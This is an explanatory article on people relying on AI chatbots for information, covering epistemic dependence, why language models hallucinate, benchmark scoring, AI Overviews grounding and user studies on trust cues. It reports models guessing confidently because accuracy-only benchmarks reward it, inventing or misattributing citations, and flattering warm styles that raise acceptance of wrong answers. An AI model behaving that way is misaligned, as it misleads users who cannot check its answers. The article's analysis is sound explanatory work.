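# Relying on AI for information: control, reliability and dependence

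## What does it mean to depend on AI for information?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that have learned from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. People now ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine, a reference book or a professional, and search engines such as Google now put AI-written answers above their lists of links. Someone who gets a fact or advice this way usually cannot inspect how the system arrived at it. The provider, the company that runs the system, decides how to train, instruct and offer it, and can also change the system.

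On 29 September 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure reported that day in ПРАЙМ's Russian news article *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). IT之家's Chinese news article *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's earlier counts of 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and over 900 million in February 2026.

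The share of this use that is information seeking is less certain. The best estimate dates from mid-2025 and comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, not peer reviewed, on about 1.1 million conversations. Search Engine Journal reported that "seeking information" rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use over a year. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, so 24% is roughly 600 million requests for information daily. The true share is probably higher, because "practical guidance" made up another 29% and a question about medicines could plausibly fall under either heading. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a broader measure from the same data, which sorts messages by intent: 49% asked for information or advice, 40% requested a piece of work and 11% only expressed something. Asking was still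 the largest category outside work in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These newer data cover only accounts that individuals manage and exclude users who give their age as under 18, so they miss most company use and many schoolchildren.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a woman types: can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?

Before the woman asked about the two drugs, a developer, often the same firm as the provider, had collected text, mostly from the Web, and trained the model on it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. In practice, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Developers rarely publish full details of their training text, so she cannot tell whether the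 model's associations between the two drugs come from a pharmacology handbook or from a forum.

The provider puts a system prompt in front of her message, a set of standing instructions on what kind of answer to give and what to avoid. These might ask for brevity, or for a line that recommends seeing a doctor. A business that buys access to the model and offers it to its own customers can add instructions too, so a pharmacy chain might instruct its chatbot to mention the chain's products. She normally sees only her own message and the reply, not these instructions.

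Many systems then search the Web. Software retrieves documents that match the user's question, attaches them to the prompt and has the model write its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. She may see a notice that a search took place and some links, but not the pages that the search passed over. An ordinary results page would have let her choose among several pages, whereas here the software chooses them before she reads anything.

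Next the model generates the text by producing a word, adding it to what is already there, and repeating. The loop contains no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the facts, though a system may run more searches or redraft before it shows a reply. A pharmacist would have asked which blood pressure tablets she takes, but the chatbot may not. She sees fluent prose, and its fluency is a poor guide to how well the evidence supports it. This can mislead people. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recounts an earlier study in which several participants found a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

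The citations, if there are any, come last. In a grounded answer, the cited sources support the claims. Sadeddine and colleagues list several ways a citation can fail, even though the link still looks like proof. The system may cite a page that merely cites the original source, attribute a claim to a real page that does not contain it, or invent the source. The last two are hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, and she can detect them only by opening the link and reading. A single paragraph on her screen is the product of at least five stages, and she can see almost none of them clearly.

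### Believing what one cannot check

She could not have checked the pharmacist either. This problem is older than AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that believing people we cannot check is often the rational thing to do.

Hardwig's argument starts with an expert, A, who has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, who has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig claims that B is then rational to believe p, even if B has not made the inquiry, could not become competent to make it, cannot judge A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. He thinks it would be absurd to say that rational belief requires evidence of one's own. Far more is known in any complex society than one person could learn, so most beliefs would then be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more.

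This leads him to the stronger conclusion that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. A layperson who insists on thinking independently about everything ends up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A patient with conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. Scientists have to rely on others too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose measurements rested on 47 recorded events. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. He concludes that either people can know things "vicariously" or only the community as a whole knows them.

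Deference has limits. B may refuse to defer if A has a stake in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. These suspicions matter more for laypeople than for A's peers, who can test the argument itself. Where the best experts disagree, B has to suspend belief or decide on non-rational grounds. A chain of deference also has to end with someone who has the evidence.

In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) disputes Hardwig's claim to believe many things with no evidence at all, arguing that we can drop the claim and the paradoxes it brings while still recognizing the importance of relying on experts. Hardwig had anticipated a similar objection, and replied that B's reasons still depend on A's whether or not an expert's word counts as evidence. Both philosophers accept this dependence, which is what matters for the woman with the tablets.

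Hardwig's argument does not carry over directly to a chatbot, because his expert is someone who has made a sustained inquiry, and predicting the next word is not an inquiry in that sense. One could treat the chatbot as a go-between that passes on what pharmacologists found. This adds a link to the formula, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist, and the woman needs a reason to think the chatbot reports the findings accurately. One could also treat it as an instrument, like a thermometer, which can be trusted without having reasons of its own so long as it has proved accurate. Either way, her belief can be rational, but only if something supports her trust in the chatbot.

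Hardwig mentions credentials and the opinion of other experts. For everyday life, we can add an expert's track record, rivals who would expose a mistake, a reputation to lose, and legal liability. A pharmacist has all four of these to some degree, while an AI system has some more than others.

**Track record** is the strongest of the four for AI, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, far more than anyone asks a pharmacist. But the record covers only the subjects and the version they tested, under the instructions it had then, and the provider may since have changed both the version and the instructions. A chatbot will answer questions about drug interactions, tenancy law and sourdough in the same even tone, but a good score on one subject is weak evidence that it is reliable on the others.

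A user can put the same question to a competing chatbot in seconds, and this may help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, while ordinary web search did not. But two models trained on largely the same web data are less independent than two pharmacists, and may make the same mistake. Hardwig also relies on peers to detect biased or dishonest experts, which they can do because experts publish or practise in view of one another. A chatbot's answer goes privately to one user, who is the person least able to spot its errors.

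Providers have a lot to lose if their reputation suffers. OpenAI alone has more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). But a provider's reputation depends on the product as a whole, so one wrong answer about a pair of drugs, which the user may never discover, barely affects it.

A pharmacist who gives harmful advice can lose their licence. The European Union's AI Act places duties such as transparency on the providers of general-purpose models, and adds risk analysis and testing for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties concern the model in general and do not by themselves make anyone liable to a person who receives a harmful answer. What that person could win in court depends on the country and the case.

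So the woman's trust in a chatbot can have a real basis, mostly in its measured performance, but a weaker one than her trust in the pharmacist. It can still be reasonable for her to ask the chatbot, but the difference seems a reason to check its answers more when the stakes are high.

### Use, reliance and dependence

Use, reliance and trust are different things, though people often treat the words as synonyms. Using a system means consulting it, while relying on it means acting on its output. Trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, so someone can distrust a chatbot and still follow its advice because it is late and the pharmacy has closed. People can rely on a system too much, by accepting output that is wrong (overreliance), or too little, by rejecting output that is right (underreliance).

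Yazan and colleagues looked for both errors in 199 people. Each person answered six factual questions and saw a chatbot's answer to each, three of them correct and three wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, and the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded where they went, but both errors persisted. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing opinions of chatbots influenced this more than anything about the answers did. Answering trivia for ten pence a question, with a chatbot that is wrong half the time, is very different from making a medical decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence that both errors persist when checking is easy than of how common they are.

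The definitions classify reliance after the fact, by whether each answer was correct. Someone who trusts a source that is right 99 times in 100 has therefore overrelied when they accept its one wrong answer, even though trusting it was reasonable. Hardwig accepts that someone who relies on an expert can likewise have good reasons to believe something false.

A workable test of dependence is to ask what a person could still find out or decide if the AI tool were wrong, changed or gone. If the woman in the earlier example gets a wrong answer, the leaflet in the medicine box might show the error, provided she reads it. A change is harder to catch. If the provider updates the model and its answers about drug interactions become slightly less cautious, she has no earlier answer to compare, and the new one looks just as normal. She would notice only if she had a source outside the system. If the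 service shuts down, whether she can still get advice depends on whether she knows whom to ring and whether anyone answers.

By this test, dependence has little to do with how often someone uses AI. A hospital pharmacist who consults a chatbot fifty times a day to save time may hardly depend on it. A man who asks it one question, with no other source and no means of judging the reply, depends on it completely for that decision. Dependence also varies by subject, and it can grow without any action by the user. A user may lose a skill she has stopped practising, which a later section discusses. The alternatives to AI may also decline. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that if readers stop visiting websites because a chatbot has already summarised them, publishers lose the income and audience that made writing worthwhile, and some may stop.

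Dependence is not bad in itself. Hardwig argued that everyone depends on others for most of what they believe and can choose only where to be self-sufficient. With AI, the worry is more that people may come to depend, without choosing to, on a source with weaker supports than the ones it replaces.

### Three kinds of control

"Staying in control" of AI can mean making one's own decisions, controlling how the tool behaves, or being able to do without it. A person can have any one of these kinds of control without the others.

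The woman decides for herself whether to swallow the ibuprofen, but how much control that gives her depends on whether she had grounds for choosing differently. The problem is greater with AI agents, which act on a person's behalf. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's agents, called dots, run continuously, watch a user's email and calendar, and flag changes without being asked, and that the user confirms every payment. The user can therefore stop a payment, but has no such veto over what the agent flags or leaves out beforehand.

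She has very little control over the tool's behaviour. She can phrase her question carefully and change a few settings, but the provider controls the training, the system prompt and the choice of model, and could change any of them before she asks the same question again. A hospital that ran a model on its own computers would have more control, since nobody outside could change the model. The answers could still be wrong, and the hospital would still be unable to manage without the model if it had let its drug reference subscriptions lapse and its staff had fallen out of the habit of looking things up.

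## How often are AI answers wrong, and why?

Published error rates for AI answers range from under 10% in some tests to more than 75% in others. The rate depends on the model, the questions, whether the model could search the Web, and what the researchers counted as an error. The woman with the blood pressure tablets has to trust a chatbot mostly on its measured performance, so it matters what these rates measure. Some errors result from the way developers train and test their models.

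### Errors that begin in training

The most developed explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur throughout its training text. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out from other people's birthdays and can learn it only if the training text contained it. But the model has learned what a birthday looks like, so it can always produce a plausible date, even when it hasn't learned the right one.

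Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task in a crude way: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off, and as an error otherwise. The test for this judge is an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. They then prove that, for a model fresh from learning to predict the next word (a stage called pretraining),

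error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration that compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off with those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit its text better just by rescaling its probabilities. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also write false ones.

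For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they derive a rule of thumb that the share of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, by contrast, because the text repeats them so often. The result holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know".

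By this account, the chatbot should answer questions about ibuprofen and a common blood pressure drug fairly well, because many pages discuss them, and questions about a rare drug less well.

The theorem applies only to pretrained models, before developers train them further, and it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, also says that hallucination is not inevitable, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

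One-off facts don't account for every error. Books and articles usually appear in several places, such as the writer's web page and other people's reference lists, so by the rule of thumb models should make few mistakes about them, but invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Other errors come from the way a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes words in chunks of several letters, while a related model that spells the word out step by step gets it right. Models also repeat some of the mistakes in their training data.

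### Why models still guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce its errors. Kalai and colleagues think guessing persists after this stage because of how models are scored. A benchmark is a standard set of questions for comparing models, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore can't lower a model's score and may raise it. Of ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and which model to release, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

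Accuracy scores can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to charge for errors, and to state the price in the question. The examiner sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right can therefore expect

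p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) If the model is 60% confident, a guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4×3 = −0.6, so it should abstain and take the zero. Under plain accuracy scoring, the same guess is worth 0.6 and abstention still earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would beat an honest "I don't know".

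The threshold t sets how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. At t = 0.5 an error cancels out one right answer, and at t = 0.9 it cancels out nine. A pub quiz might justify t = 0, whereas a question about mixing medicines seems to call for 0.9 or more. As Kalai and colleagues concede, people rarely tell a chatbot their threshold.

They tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also built a simple safeguard in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. GPT-5 made fewer errors with the safeguard, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so it would have looked worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When each error was penalized by one point, the safeguard raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated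 the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

In the same experiment, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models may not respond to the stated threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, on models far weaker than the leading ones, but it suggests that a high abstention rate is poor evidence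 that a model knows when it is likely to be wrong.

The arithmetic of the scoring argument is hard to dispute, but there is less evidence for the causal claim that models guess because leaderboards reward it. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage one particular safeguard, not how any company chose its models. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer can release a more cautious model without any change to the leaderboards. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors were at OpenAI, which benefits from an explanation that spreads responsibility across the whole field. The explanation may still be right, but providers probably have more freedom to reduce guessing than it implies.

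### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. The model being tested has no access to the Web and is told to answer only if it is confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model grades the replies. In one question, the model must give the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is wrong.

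The benchmark reports three measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partially correct answers and abstentions.
- **Net score** is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

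Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 12 wrong, and declines to answer 28. Its accuracy is 60%. Its hallucination rate is the share of the other 40 questions that it answered wrongly, which is 12/40, or 30%. Its net score is 60 − 12 = 48.

The 30% hallucination rate describes what the model does when it lacks the answer. People can easily misread it as the share of answers that are false. The model gave 72 answers, of which 60 were right, so 83% of its answers were correct and 17% were wrong. A user would care most about the 83%, but it is not one of the three measures.

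Version 1.1 of the benchmark appeared in October 2026. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first by net score, with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

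We can use these figures to estimate how many questions in 100 each of two models got right and wrong. The table compares these estimates with the hypothetical model's results. The last column applies the penalty of 3 points per error that goes with a threshold of 0.75. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
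|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 60 | 12 | 28 | 30% | 48 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, which puts it clearly ahead on accuracy, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 8 points lower. If a wrong answer loses three times as many, its score falls almost to zero. The last column is a rough guide, because Claude Fable 5.1 might have abstained more if its instructions had stated this larger penalty. Someone who can check every answer might reasonably prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who can't.

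A very low hallucination rate can also mislead. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, yet its net score was not among the top three. With so few errors, it could only have missed the top three by answering no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero but would be useless. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have come fourth out of 36 on the first version of the benchmark, because only three models had net scores above zero.

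Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in that first round, in November 2025, at 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Subtracting 4.8 from 54 doesn't measure a year's progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which by itself lowers most models' scores. But a harder test cannot explain a higher top score, so the leading models have become much better at recalling facts, at declining to guess, or both.

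Memorised test questions are also an unlikely explanation. Developers could have trained on the public questions, but across 86 models Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on public and private questions.

The error rates come from hard tests. The models had to answer from memory, and only an expert would be expected to know the answers.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

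Searching the Web should help with rare facts, since the software can fetch a page that states them. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, work this way. In Google's testing, its Gemini 3 model by itself gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results first.

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, for an outside check of Google's AI overviews. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, describes two rounds of 4,326 searches using the SimpleQA questions. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

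According to Oumi's published account of its method, its software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, converted the image to text and downloaded the passages the overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every statement in the overview against the linked passages.

The second check was whether the answer was grounded, meaning that its links supported it. Among correct overviews, the share that were not fully grounded rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Google's overviews were correct more often in February (91%, up from 85%), but the share that were both correct and fully grounded fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44), close to the 39% that Oumi reports.

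A grounded answer can still be wrong if the system faithfully repeats a source that is wrong, and a correct answer may not be grounded if the system has the fact from its training or from a page it does not cite. In one example from the Miami Herald article, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, though the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Google linked to an undated Facebook post, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a better source would have helped. In another example, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the right page, which lists him.

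Grounding is useful because it makes answers easier to check. If the linked passage supports the claim, the woman with the tablets only has to judge the passage and who wrote it. Otherwise, she has to do her own search, even if the answer is true. The next section discusses whether people notice unsupported claims.

For the 56% figure, an overview counted as ungrounded if any statement in it lacked support, even an aside unrelated to the question, whereas the test of correctness covered only the answer to the question. Of the individual statements, 67% had support. The company also admits that it could not see what text Gemini had used. Google may have drawn on other parts of the linked pages, or on pages it did not list. The 56% is therefore better evidence of what readers will find in the linked passages than of whether the answer had any basis.

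Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. Oumi uses it for any statement that the supplied text does not support, even a true one, and on this basis says that a third of claims are hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), drawing on earlier research, distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the model received. Oumi's figure concerns faithfulness, so it does not mean that a third of what Google tells people is false.

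Google called the study seriously flawed, saying that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied to the first objection that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same accuracy on Google's own corrected version of the test, which Google prefers. That is a fair answer, though a three-point difference matters more when the whole error rate is nine percent. The reply does not address the second objection.

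The company's account of the study also advertises its platform, with free credits for new users, and a finding that half of AI Overviews are untrustworthy helps to sell software that detects unsupported claims. HallOumi++ had not been released when the account appeared, so outsiders could not rerun that part of the test. The account describes a hand check of only 25 accurate overviews. The accuracy figures are better supported because they rest on a published set of answers and another company's model.

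### From test scores to everyday questions

Someone who asks 20 questions of a system that is right 91% of the time has only about a 15% chance of getting 20 right answers (0.91^20 ≈ 0.15). On average, 1.8 of the answers will be wrong. At 99% accuracy, the chance of 20 right answers would be 82%. Both percentages assume that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster by topic, so a person may see none in 20 answers about a famous battle but many in 20 answers about a village council.

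It also assumes that everyday questions are about as hard as SimpleQA's, which is doubtful. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the makers of SimpleQA kept questions that at least one AI model had failed, and designed the test for models without web access. Most people search for less obscure facts than the years in which a little-known politician was vice president. This suggests the error rate on ordinary factual searches is lower than 9%.

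In another respect, the benchmark is too easy. Each question has one short, undisputed answer and contains everything needed to find it. The woman's question leaves out which tablets she takes, so a chatbot should ask her, but a test that marks one-line answers can't give credit for that. The 91% is therefore very little evidence of how well or badly chatbots handle questions that call for advice or judgement.

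For the same reason, the estimate in the Miami Herald article that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour deserves caution. It applies the benchmark's error rate to all the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles in a year, as if every search produced an overview and every question were as hard as those in the test. The study also did not measure what people would have found without the overviews. Ordinary web pages contain errors too, so, as The Decoder notes, it is unknown whether AI Overviews leave people better or worse informed than a list of links would.

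Answers about the news have done worse in tests, though by a broader standard. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, and gave enough context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

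The 45% therefore can't be compared directly with Google's 9%, because an answer could have every fact right and still fail for crediting the wrong outlet. An equally strict test of AI Overviews, requiring each to be both correct and fully supported, would have failed 61% of them in February 2026. News is also hard for language models, because the facts may have changed since their training, and a page that was right last month can be wrong today. Providers have since replaced the models that the journalists tested, so the study is a poor guide to how often today's chatbots get the news wrong. Its more lasting finding is that serious factual errors were less common than poor sourcing, which a reader can miss entirely if the answer sounds right.

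## How can a user judge whether an answer is reliable?

The woman with the blood pressure tablets now has an answer on her screen, perhaps with a few links under it. Unlike a tester, she has no list of known answers to check it against, so she can judge it only by what she sees and what she is willing to look up. Researchers have tested most of the visible cues on people, and some of the most reassuring ones are poor guides to whether an answer is right.

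### Confidence, length and warmth

A model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, so researchers can compare the probability of its chosen answer with a person's estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues did this for multiple-choice and short-answer questions in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments were also a poorer guide to which answers were right than the models' probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

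The model has some information about its own reliability that users don't see. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the model's explanations to match its confidence, people judged the reliability of its answers more accurately. Users can't do this rewording themselves. They can ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is also generated text, and it helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

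People seem to rely on a stated certainty percentage whether or not it is informative. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged the verdicts of an AI fact-checking system, which showed its certainty beside each verdict. The researchers picked the cases so that high and low percentages went equally often with right and wrong verdicts, which made the percentage useless for judging whether a verdict was right. Participants still accepted 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

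Friendliness may mislead people too. Yazan and colleagues had a model rewrite each neutral answer in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Participants with the warm chatbot did not check less often, and they were not significantly less accurate. Choosing the chatbot's wrong answer more often need not lower accuracy much, because each question had four options, and someone who rejected that answer could still pick another wrong one. The evidence for the effect is fairly thin (p = 0.03, in a study that tested many effects), and the effect was no longer significant when right and wrong answers were combined. But participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the experiment compared a friendly manner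 with a very friendly one.

Hunches did not help much in the same experiment. Participants who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong, and were slightly less accurate overall. They rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided to reject the chatbot's answer.

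Users may miss hallucinations that look plausible, even though many believe they can spot a bad answer by its quality. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds of the chatbot users among them had noticed a hallucination, and more than half of that group said poor content had given it away. A survey can count only the hallucinations that people noticed, which are the ones that looked wrong. One participant had not noticed any but could not rule out having been affected.

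### Explanations, sources and warnings

An explanation should help a user judge an answer, since it gives them something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, they saw an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came alone, while others came with an explanation, three links, or both.

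The first two columns of figures below show the share of participants who chose Theta's answer. The last column combines them to estimate how many questions people would answer correctly with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, assuming they treated it as they treated Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Estimated accuracy with a 90% accurate chatbot |
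|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree more whether or not Theta was right, so they worked more as persuasion than as evidence. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although two thirds of participants still accepted a wrong answer that had sources beside it. Sources alone gave the best protection against errors, but by the same calculation, people get more answers right with both sources and an explanation once a chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. That calculation counts every error equally, so someone who mainly fears one serious mistake might do better with sources alone.

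Participants caught more errors when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, against 83% of those with consistent ones. This suggests checking whether the parts of an explanation agree and doing any arithmetic it contains. However, a consistent explanation doesn't show that the answer is right, since the other nine wrong answers also had consistent explanations.

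Most participants in the same experiment (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. On average, participants opened links in about a quarter of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, against 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also all real and mostly accurate, which users cannot count on, as the previous section showed for Google's overviews. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 other people think aloud while using ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%, so people probably check more when a researcher is watching.

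Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to track whether 199 chatbot users also visited ordinary web pages. Of these, 82 did so for all six questions and 63 never did. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people visited were ones the chatbot had linked. Those who checked nearly always ran their own search, perhaps because the researchers had put a search button on the page. Workplace surveys also suggest that many people don't check, though they rely on self-reports. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

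The low rates may be due more to inconvenience than to indifference. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents on the same page as each verdict, one click away, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three of the 208 participants opened none. Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, distinguishing between them far better than participants in the experiment with Theta did. Part of the difference between the experiments comes from the design. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, so they could reject a wrong verdict without knowing the right one. The researchers had also told them to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable.

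Participants in this study also checked less when they were given an explanation. Among those who saw only a verdict and a percentage, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also read an explanation. Participants did not always read the evidence well. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so some participants guessed at a source's quality from its writing and took statistics as a sign that it was respectable.

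Most chatbots also carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a warning with fuller ones in an experiment on health questions with 500 people. The fuller warnings were a series of cards, each about one risk. Some groups got cards about general risks and others got cards about health risks, and half of these groups also read an explanation of how language models come to produce such errors. All participants then looked at prepared health conversations and rated how much they trusted chatbots for health information and how confident they felt deciding when to rely on one.

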